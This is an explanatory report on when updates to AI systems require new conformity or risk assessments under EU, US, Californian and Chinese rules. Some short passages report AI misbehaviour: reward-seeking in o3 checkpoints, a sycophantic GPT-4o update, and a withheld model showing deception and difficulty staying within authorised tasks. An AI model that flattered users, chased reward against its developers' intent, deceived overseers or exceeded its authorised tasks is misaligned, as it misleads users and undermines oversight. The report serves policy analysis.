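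Providers of systems that do have a conformity assessment have an incentive to describe changes as minor. The provider decides whether a change is substantial, and for most listed uses it would also carry out any new assessment itself. Article 43(4) doesn't require it to notify anyone when it decides that a change is not substantial. It could also divide a large change into small steps, none of which looks substantial. An inspector can later compare versions using the technical file, but first needs a reason to check.

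If an authority later decides that an update was substantial, the provider will have been supplying a system without the required assessment, possibly to hundreds of customers. Large companies with legal departments will probably take that risk seriously, but a small vendor that updates its product every fortnight may never consider whether an update is substantial.

### The Commission's promised guidelines

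Guidelines could settle many of these cases, but as of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published even a draft on substantial modification. IPEX, a site where EU parliaments and institutions share documents, lists guidelines on the subject as under preparation, and in June 2026 CERRE was still making suggestions for them. The long draft from May doesn't settle these cases because it deals only with classification and leaves compliance duties to later documents, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

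Other items on the list have moved ahead. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* shows that the questionnaire for deployers has reached consultation. The July amendments set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the AI Act with product-safety laws, but they didn't set a deadline for guidelines on substantial modification. Providers preparing for December 2027 have to write their first assessments without knowing how much detail about future changes the Commission will accept, and those that leave something out may need a second assessment.

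CERRE recommends that the guidelines combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and don't count. The guidelines could also sort changes by whether they affect the model (fine-tuning), the system around it (connecting a new data source or rewriting the standing instructions) or the safeguards (replacing an output filter). CERRE suggests borrowing from EU guidance on medical devices, which pairs examples of significant and non-significant software changes with a flowchart. It wants engineers as well as lawyers to be able to use the result, which seems right because engineers will often be the first to know about a change.

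### A broad test or a narrow one

CERRE argues for a fairly narrow test for when an update requires a new assessment. Developers update AI systems constantly, and some providers would stop improving their products if they had to reassess them after routine updates. CERRE also points out that providers must monitor their systems after launch, so updates that don't require reassessment still get some scrutiny. As a safeguard, it suggests that the Commission consider periodic reviews of whether many small updates have added up to a large one. Some of CERRE's member companies could benefit from a narrow test, although according to the paper they aren't responsible for its contents.

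The main argument for a broad test is that the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its effects. A small edit to a scoring weight can change who gets an interview, while a complete rewrite of the database code might not affect applicants at all. Monitoring after launch is a weak protection because it detects harm only after the update has affected people. In hiring, it may not detect much even then, since employers rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed.

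A broad test would also be less of a burden than its critics suggest, at least for most systems on the high-risk list. Their providers don't have to wait for an outside assessor, and if the Blue Guide's approach applies here, they only have to redo the parts of the assessment that the change affected. Retraining on fresh data might then require new accuracy and bias tests and an updated file, which a careful provider would produce anyway. The critics' objection is stronger for products such as medical devices, where an outside body may have to examine the change while the provider waits.

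The better compromise is probably to test every retrained or updated model but require a new conformity assessment only when the results fall outside a range set in advance. CERRE's suggestion of performance thresholds, where feasible, comes close to this. Providers would then need evidence to call an update minor, but could still release routine updates within days. Much would depend on which results the threshold covers. A threshold based on overall accuracy would have passed the retrained hiring tool, whose accuracy stayed at 90% while it became markedly worse at judging applicants over 50.

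## Changes approved in advance

US medical-device law lets manufacturers retrain some models without a new review if the results stay within preset limits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a list of future changes when it reviews the device. It calls this list a predetermined change control plan, or change plan for short. The EU's AI Act also exempts changes that a provider determined in advance, but for most uses on its high-risk list, nobody outside the company has to approve them.

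### Software changes without a plan

Without a change plan, the manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA for many software updates. The rule depends on how the device first reached the market. On the 510(k) route, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show safety and effectiveness directly. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices that have no equivalent on the market.

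According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a 510(k) device needs a new submission if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it is a major change to the intended use. A device with premarket approval needs one for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, significantly or not, with some exceptions. The manufacturer only has to document smaller changes in its own quality system and, for devices with premarket approval, list them in periodic reports to the FDA.

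Both rules apply to improvements as well as to changes that make a device worse. If retraining helps scan-reading software find many more tumours, its effectiveness has changed significantly, so the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to release the new version. Because the 510(k) rule covers changes that "could" have a significant effect, a manufacturer can't wait for proof of an effect before asking for permission.

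### The legal basis

The FDA proposed change plans for AI devices in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The change must keep the device within its intended use. Section 515C applies to devices in general, but the FDA has separate guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024. The current version, from August 2025, keeps the same three-part plan.

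The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. The manufacturer can't easily change the plan instead, because most changes need a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes.

### What a plan contains

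A plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each intended change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from additional scanners, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

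The modification protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It covers four topics:

1. Data, including how the manufacturer will collect new cases and keep test cases hidden from the people who train the model.
2. Retraining, including which parts of the model may change and what prompts a new round, such as a shift in the incoming data.
3. Performance evaluation, with the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks fixed beforehand.
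4. Updates, including how users will learn about a new version and how the manufacturer will monitor it.

If a retrained model misses a pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old version, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan and test again. Repeated testing raises the chance that a bad model will pass by luck. If each bad model has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that tries ten of them has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias if they reuse test data.

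The third part is the impact assessment. For each change, the manufacturer compares the original device with a version that has only that change, and describes the benefits, the risks and how the planned tests address them. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and their cumulative effect. For example, a skin-lesion tool might work well with a new phone camera, and work equally well after retraining on images from the old camera, but the retrained tool might do badly with the new camera.

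The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it isn't satisfied with the plan, it can authorise the device without one. Once it has authorised a plan, it doesn't intend to review the manufacturer's changes again if they follow the plan.

### A patient monitor, retrained twice

In one hypothetical example from the guidance, intensive care software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The authorised plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

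The guidance leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 92% and the margin is two percentage points. The retrained model detects 91.5% of 2,500 test emergencies, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90.4% to 92.6%. The whole interval is above 90%, so the manufacturer can release the update without asking the FDA if false alarms have also fallen significantly. With only 440 emergencies, the same 91.5% would have an interval of about 88.9% to 94.1%, and the model would fail because the interval extends below 90%. The manufacturer therefore needs a test large enough to show that sensitivity hasn't fallen by more than the margin.

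This plan compares every version with the original device. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose 1.5 percentage points of sensitivity and still pass, leaving sensitivity at 84.5%. The FDA expects plans to compare a new version with both the original and the one it would replace.

In the guidance's other scenario, the manufacturer retrains the same model and finds that false alarms and sensitivity haven't changed, but that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, which requires a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The example gives less guidance on a manufacturer that releases the same model without mentioning the new ability. Nurses might still get earlier alarms and come to rely on them.

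The guidance draws similar lines for other hypothetical devices:

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | Using a thermal camera, or selling a version directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
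| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to find more of them, and supporting more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The ventilator example is the strictest. The plan listed the change, and the new model may be good, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because it couldn't follow the test method it had promised to use.

### The European rule for systems that keep learning

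The AI Act has a special rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch. Under the second paragraph of Article 43(4), changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical means that will keep the system compliant. CERRE thinks the rule can cover learning from users or from the system's surroundings, as long as the changes stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

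Suppose a credit-scoring tool adjusts itself every week as borrowers repay or default. The provider can't list the tool's parameters in advance, but it could set a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap between groups of applicants, and program the tool to return to its last acceptable version if it breaches either limit. The FDA similarly suggests "boundaries or guardrails" on how far automatic updates can go.

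It isn't clear whether such a range would satisfy the AI Act. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a journal article, notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. It also finds no direct equivalent of "substantial modification" in the EU's medical-device rules, which handle changes mainly through manufacturers' quality systems and oversight by outside assessors. A device maker could therefore plan a change properly under the AI Act and still have to clear it under the device rules.

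The larger difference from the American system is who judges the plan. An FDA reviewer can reject a vague plan before anyone relies on it, whereas in the EU the providers of credit-scoring and hiring tools decide for themselves whether their plans are good enough. A provider may not learn that its plan is too vague until an authority investigates, and by then the tool could have been changing for years. Outside assessors play a larger part for AI in regulated products and for some biometric systems.

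China is more restrictive than either. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, an article on the Chinese medical-device regulator, a device isn't allowed to learn while in use, and a new algorithm normally requires a new submission. Retraining the same algorithm on new data requires a new submission only if its performance differs by a statistically significant amount from that of the last registered version.

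Under that test, a manufacturer that compares the two versions on fewer patients is more likely to avoid a review, unless the regulator insists on a large enough sample. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 88%, a comparison based on 200 patients for each version wouldn't find a significant difference, while one based on 20,000 would. The FDA's patient-monitor example creates the opposite incentive, because a small sample makes its test harder to pass.

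### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reviewed the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found change plans for 28 of them, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, four were for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. US manufacturers made 17 of the 28. The FDA didn't finalise its guidance on these plans until December 2024, so the share may have grown since.

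Over 1,500 AI devices had FDA authorisation by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a paper proposing a system for monitoring them. Most stay locked after authorisation, meaning the model changes only when the manufacturer updates it. A locked model's performance can still change, because the patients and scanners it is used with change. The FDA's database of adverse events can't show a gradual decline, because nobody has to report one.

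The number of plans is also a poor measure of how well they work, since a manufacturer may never use its plan. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a disease that scars the lungs), did use its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The protocol also set a limit on how much worse the retrained version could perform than the previous one for subgroups of patients. This is sensible, but small losses for a subgroup could add up over several updates if each version is compared only with the one before it.

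Outsiders would find it hard to check most devices for such losses. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, only 73 had public summaries with data on patients' sex, and only 26 had summaries with data on race or ethnicity. Without published figures on how well a device worked for a group before an update, nobody outside the company and the FDA can tell whether the update made it worse for that group.

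### An approved update that disturbs other systems

Even a good change plan can miss effects on other systems, as CERRE's hospital example shows. After a vendor recalibrates its surgical risk score under a change plan, a ward monitor that uses looser alarm thresholds for patients scored as low-risk may overlook more patients who are deteriorating. The monitor's output goes to another system, which helps allocate intensive-care beds and decide when patients can go home.

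Suppose the old score overstated the risk for elderly patients and put 300 of every 1,000 surgical patients in the high-risk class. The new version puts 220 there, so the ward monitor applies its looser alarm thresholds to 80 more patients per 1,000, many of them elderly. These patients may in fact be less likely to have complications. But the monitor's vendor tested those thresholds on a low-risk group with few patients like them, and their vital signs may change differently when something goes wrong. A late alarm would also make a patient appear healthier than they are in the bed-allocation system.

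The FDA's guidance touches on this problem by asking manufacturers whether they need to test a device alongside other equipment that its output affects. But a vendor with customers in 200 hospitals may not know what each hospital has connected to the device's output. The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after launch, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. This monitoring could catch the problem, but probably only after the update has reached patients.

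A change plan could reduce the risk by limiting how many patients an update may move from one risk class to another, even if the moves make the score more accurate. It could also require the vendor to give hospitals notice and let them run the old and new versions side by side. The hospital is best placed to do this testing because only it knows how the systems fit together, but it would need capable staff and the power to delay an update that the regulator has already approved.

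### Can a general-purpose model have a change plan?

A plan works only if someone can describe the changes in advance. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually lack a first conformity assessment for a defined purpose, so there is no baseline against which to compare a new version.

The main objection to using plans for general-purpose models is that an update can add abilities that nobody planned to test. This happened when the patient monitor was retrained, even though its model had only one job, and developers of general-purpose models often update them precisely to add abilities. A developer could promise to run a thousand tests on every new version, but good results would show little about uses that the tests didn't cover. The FDA's current format is also a poor fit for a manufacturer that rents its model from another company. The manufacturer would have to describe how the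 model's training and test data relate to earlier versions and justify changes to the architecture, and the model's developer may not share that information.

The best reply is that a regulator can approve limits on what a product does and ignore how the model inside it changes. For a tool that drafts hospital discharge letters, the plan could allow any new model that leaves out medicines and invents facts no more often than the original did, when tested on 2,000 fresh sets of patient notes. The manufacturer wouldn't need to know how the new model was trained, but it would need to make sure that its supplier couldn't replace the model before the tests were complete. It would hardly matter if the new model were also much better at writing software, because the product only drafts letters.

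The FDA is considering how to regulate devices of this kind. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the proposed approach as "competency-based" in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious its mistakes would be. The agency has received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and hasn't settled on a policy.

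The two risk factors in the FDA's paper also give a rough idea of where change plans could work. The letter-drafting tool is a good candidate because it has one task and a doctor can correct the draft. If the manufacturer lets it order tests and book appointments, far more can go wrong and the number of necessary checks grows quickly. For a general-purpose model offered to anyone for almost any use, a plan could still set how the developer will test each version and which results require an outside review. But the developer would also have to look for new abilities each time, so the plan wouldn't save much of the work of a new assessment.

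## New versions of a frontier model from the same developer

Developers of frontier models release new versions every few weeks, and no regulator approves the changes in advance. The law therefore has to specify which versions need another risk assessment. California requires one if the developer has "substantially modified" the model. The EU treats later versions as the same model and requires its provider to keep assessing it.

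### Why the version number settles nothing

A developer can choose a version number for marketing reasons, and the number doesn't show whether the developer repeated pre-training, the first stage of training. Many new versions come from post-training, which covers all the training after that stage. Others keep the same parameters but can use more tools or more run-time compute.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. The researchers surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning, access to tools, better prompts, and generating many answers and picking the best. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than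 a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

On those figures, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could perform on some benchmark like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold, while its official compute total would rise by less than 3 × 10^23 FLOP. However, the survey covered models that are now obsolete, and the gains from different techniques can't just be multiplied together, because two techniques may fix the same weakness.

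Later results separate the effects of training and run-time compute more clearly. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied only reinforcement learning to one pre-trained model, which raised its score on a mathematics competition for American school students from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because a computer can check the answers, so gains in other fields may be smaller.

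Post-training can also change how a model tends to behave. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the rewarded behavior more often.

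An assessment can go out of date even when the developer changes nothing, because people find better ways to use the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

### California's undefined phrase

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. The report includes information such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, a developer can instead include all this in a system card, the safety document customarily published with a model. The developer can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe what it removed, as far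 as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The report doesn't have to explain what changed. A company below the revenue threshold could therefore reuse the original's report for a heavily modified version, changing only the release date. Large developers have to disclose more, but according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law doesn't set a particular standard for the disclosures. A developer could test the new version differently from the old one, leaving readers unable to compare them.

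SB 53 defines a dozen terms, but not "substantially modified". Lawmakers could have used the definition in AB 2013, a 2024 California law on disclosing training data. That law defines a substantial modification as an update to an AI system that "materially changes its functionality or performance", including through retraining or fine-tuning. A court might borrow this definition, but SB 53 doesn't refer to it, and the definition would cover many routine updates.

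SB 53 requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so a test written there becomes binding. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The committee's analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million.

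Smaller frontier developers also have to report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to write a framework. They may therefore have no definition of "substantially modified" to follow, either in the statute or in a published company policy.

Some large developers haven't explained what counts as a substantial modification either. OpenAI's framework contains no test for one. OpenAI comes closest when it promises to update its reports on models subject to the EU AI Act if there are reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. In its first framework to comply with SB 53, xAI (2025) said it might share benchmark results after "new major releases". In the version that took effect in June 2026, xAI (2026) commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. Neither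 version has a test for a substantial modification.

California's Attorney General could treat these omissions as a failure to provide a description the law requires. The companies could reply that they describe when they reassess models, and that the law doesn't require a numerical threshold. This reply is weaker for xAI, because its list of occasions when it may run a test doesn't show when it must publish a report.

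There is a reasonable case for letting developers decide which changes count as substantial, because they know which changes matter and a definition written in 2025 might soon be outdated. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, wants a federal law with flexible standards that can change as practice improves. It also wants developers to update system cards when they substantially modify a model, though its summary of the proposal doesn't define "substantially modify" either. The drawback, as with the EU's high-risk systems, is that each company judges its own changes, so two companies could treat the same change differently.

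A usable rule wouldn't be hard to write. A developer could commit to a new report whenever a version gains more than five points on any of its dangerous-capability tests, receives a new class of tools, or can use ten times as much run-time compute. The developer should compare each new version with the last one it reported on, so that small gains can't add up unreported.

In New York and Illinois, too, the duty to report on later versions depends on whether the developer has substantially modified the model. The main practical difference may be Illinois's yearly audit, because an auditor could ask why an update had no report and look at the developer's internal test results. In California, an outsider would normally have to persuade the Attorney General to investigate.

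### The same model throughout its life

In the EU, the systemic-risk duties continue from one version to the next because the European Commission treats the versions as part of a single life cycle. The provider therefore doesn't need to decide whether an update is big enough to restart the duties. The life cycle includes work that others do on the provider's behalf, and the Commission also uses it to count training compute.

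The Commission chose this broad definition because developers' methods make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. They merge the parameters of several models, store parameters at lower precision to save memory, or distil a large model into a small one. Distillation remains difficult to classify. A small model that a provider trains from scratch on a larger model's outputs looks like a new model because it has its own pre-training run, but the guidelines also list distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart.

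The provider must keep its technical documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy throughout the model's life. The guidelines suggest that the provider meet its continuous duty to assess systemic risk by combining ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals.

EU law could therefore treat five products with different names as one model, or two products with the same name as different models. A provider gains nothing by calling an update minor, and it doesn't have to redo all its paperwork after a small change. But a continuous duty is easy to postpone because it may have no specific deadline. Outsiders also rarely know which versions share a pre-training run.

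### The Code of Practice's dates and events

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets some deadlines for this continuous duty. The Code is voluntary, and following it is one way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories write one company-wide framework, plus a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. They send both to the AI Office unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions in a Model Report.

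A signatory's framework must set and justify trigger points for "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests. The trigger points could be dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development, or increases in user access, tools or run-time compute. A provider might test a model every time post-training compute grows by a tenth, and again before letting it use a web browser. If the results are worrying, the provider has to widen the assessment or carry out a full one.

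In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

The provider must do this before it first places a model on the market. It must do it again, and update the Model Report, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples:

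1. A condition that the provider itself listed as invalidating its case has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (what it has access to) have changed or will change materially, for instance through post-training, tools or run-time compute.
3. The model's use, or the way companies build it into systems, has changed or will change materially.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
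5. Better test methods or other new evidence suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The second example covers all the ways of improving a model that its version number may not reflect. But a change matters only if it weakens the provider's case for accepting the model's risks. Suppose that case rests on the model solving 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, when the provider has set its limit at 40%. The case probably still holds if an update raises the score to 24%, but it clearly fails if the score reaches 45%. A provider with a wide safety margin can therefore make more changes between full assessments, which is fair if its tests are accurate.

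If a deliberate change triggers the update, the provider must complete the assessment and the new report before it offers the changed model on the market. For other triggers, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so. The provider should give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full one.

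Each updated report includes a changelog, which SB 53 doesn't require. The report must also outline how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. The outline is a little like the FDA's change plans, but the AI Office doesn't approve it, and the provider must still assess the changes described in it.

A separate rule covers updates that nobody thought important. For its most capable models on the market, the provider must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update in three cases:

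- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- A more capable model will reach the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the provider has identified.

The third case is part of a lighter set of rules for models that resemble one the provider already understands well. Broadly, the newer model must not create materially different risks, score higher on relevant tests or have a known difference that makes it more dangerous. The provider must explain in the Model Report how the model meets these criteria. It then doesn't need independent outside evaluators and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, doesn't have to publish summaries of its framework and report.

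This approach suits a smaller, cheaper variant of a leading model. It is riskier for a new version of the leading model itself, because it depends on the provider knowing that the version hasn't gained a dangerous ability, and outside evaluators are there partly to find abilities the provider missed.

OpenAI's public framework is looser than the six-month rule. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its reports every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't "materially" changed. The Code's exception doesn't include the word "materially", and it also requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged. OpenAI's lighter evaluations are also optional, like xAI's. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of its EU framework, so the full version may be stricter.

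### GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-Codex

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (April 2025) quoted the company as saying that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate card. No law required one at the time. OpenAI had a point, because it was already developing more capable reasoning models, and a long report on every lesser model would take time that its testers could use elsewhere.

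The same explanation might not work under SB 53, which defines a frontier model by training compute and doesn't exempt a developer's second-best model. If GPT-4.1 took more than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI would now have to publish a report with it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used. If the model exceeded the EU's lower threshold, a signatory to the Code could claim that it was similarly safe to an earlier model, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office, and the public might not see any of it.

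On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, a tendency known as sycophancy, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that its standard evaluations and a small A/B test had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block future launches.

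SB 53 would probably not have helped here. Flattery falls far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, so a complete transparency report could have left it out. The Code comes closer to covering this case, since it covers changes in propensities and OpenAI now counts harmful manipulation among its systemic risks. But the provider needs reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier assessment no longer holds, and OpenAI's tests hadn't provided clear grounds. The lesson for developers is to test for more kinds of change. xAI's 2025 framework, for example, listed a sycophancy benchmark among the tests the company might use to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

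The third dispute directly concerned SB 53. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as combining the coding performance of one earlier model with the reasoning of another. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had published a system card, but the group alleged that the company hadn't applied safeguards that its own framework required.

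GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required special protections against a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the protections were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies.

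Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any doubt before the release. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI's weakest point is that it explained its interpretation in the system card released with the model instead of amending the framework first. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. The law excuses false or misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. If the framework's wording was ambiguous, though, OpenAI may not have failed to follow it.

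A developer can reduce this legal risk by promising less in the legally binding document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and designated it as its SB 53 framework. It kept the older Preparedness Framework, the document at issue in the dispute, for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic had already separated its SB 53 framework from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating the documents makes it clearer which promises are binding, but a promise that appears only in the voluntary document is probably harder to enforce. Developers still can't make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

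### Four models in seven weeks

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis (November 2026) in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Three weeks earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on Artificial Analysis's index. All three are called Gemini 4, but you can't tell from the names whether they share a pre-training run. If they do, the EU treats them as one model that needs an updated report after each change that undermines the last assessment. Otherwise, each needs its own full assessment before launch.

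At this pace, the Code's six-month rule has little effect. A provider can usually say that a more capable model is less than a month away, and its older models soon stop being among its most capable. The Code therefore relies almost entirely on the assessment before each release. If versions appear every two weeks and a full assessment takes six weeks, the provider will have three assessments under way at once and will start each one without the previous one's results. This gives it a strong reason to reuse old findings or to describe a version as similarly safe.

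The Code could also become outdated. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led drafting of its safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A company that kept releasing models at Google's autumn pace would release dozens between reviews.

A developer that releases models frequently can still test each version carefully and hold one back. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.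 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

GPT-6.1 Astra was numbered as a small update to GPT-6 Astra, but its problems were serious enough to stop the release. SB 53 didn't require a transparency report on it because OpenAI never deployed it, and the report on GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't have to mention what went wrong. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines count GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as one model if they came from the same pre-training run. The AI Office would then have good grounds to ask what the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found and how OpenAI fixed the problems before it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

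## Fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer

In the EU, later versions of a general-purpose model count as the same model only if the original provider makes them or has someone make them on its behalf. Anyone else who alters the model is a downstream modifier, such as a law firm that trains it on the firm's old contracts or a hobbyist who downloads it and trains it to stop refusing requests. Under the AI Act's recitals, a downstream modifier can turn a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much change that takes.

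### The one-third test

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative criterion, which is easier to check, is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

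Many developers keep their training compute secret. If nobody could expect the modifier to know the figure, and the modifier can't estimate it either, a fixed amount replaces the one-third line:

| Original model | Main line | Fallback if the original compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, no systemic risk | A third of the original's training compute | A third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
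| General-purpose, systemic risk | A third of the original's training compute | A third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) initially proposed fixed thresholds for everyone, at roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 for those with systemic risk. The final version uses a relative threshold, with fixed thresholds only as a fallback. The fallback is easy to mistake for the rule, partly because of the earlier proposal. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed threshold could cover a modification of a large model but not the same modification of a small one.

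The fallback threshold is usually lower, and therefore stricter, than the main threshold. A general-purpose model has usually taken at least 10^23 FLOP to train, and one with systemic risk at least 10^25, so a third of the model's actual training compute is usually above the fallback. A developer that keeps its compute secret therefore makes customers who fine-tune its model more likely to become providers.

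### A 70-billion-parameter example

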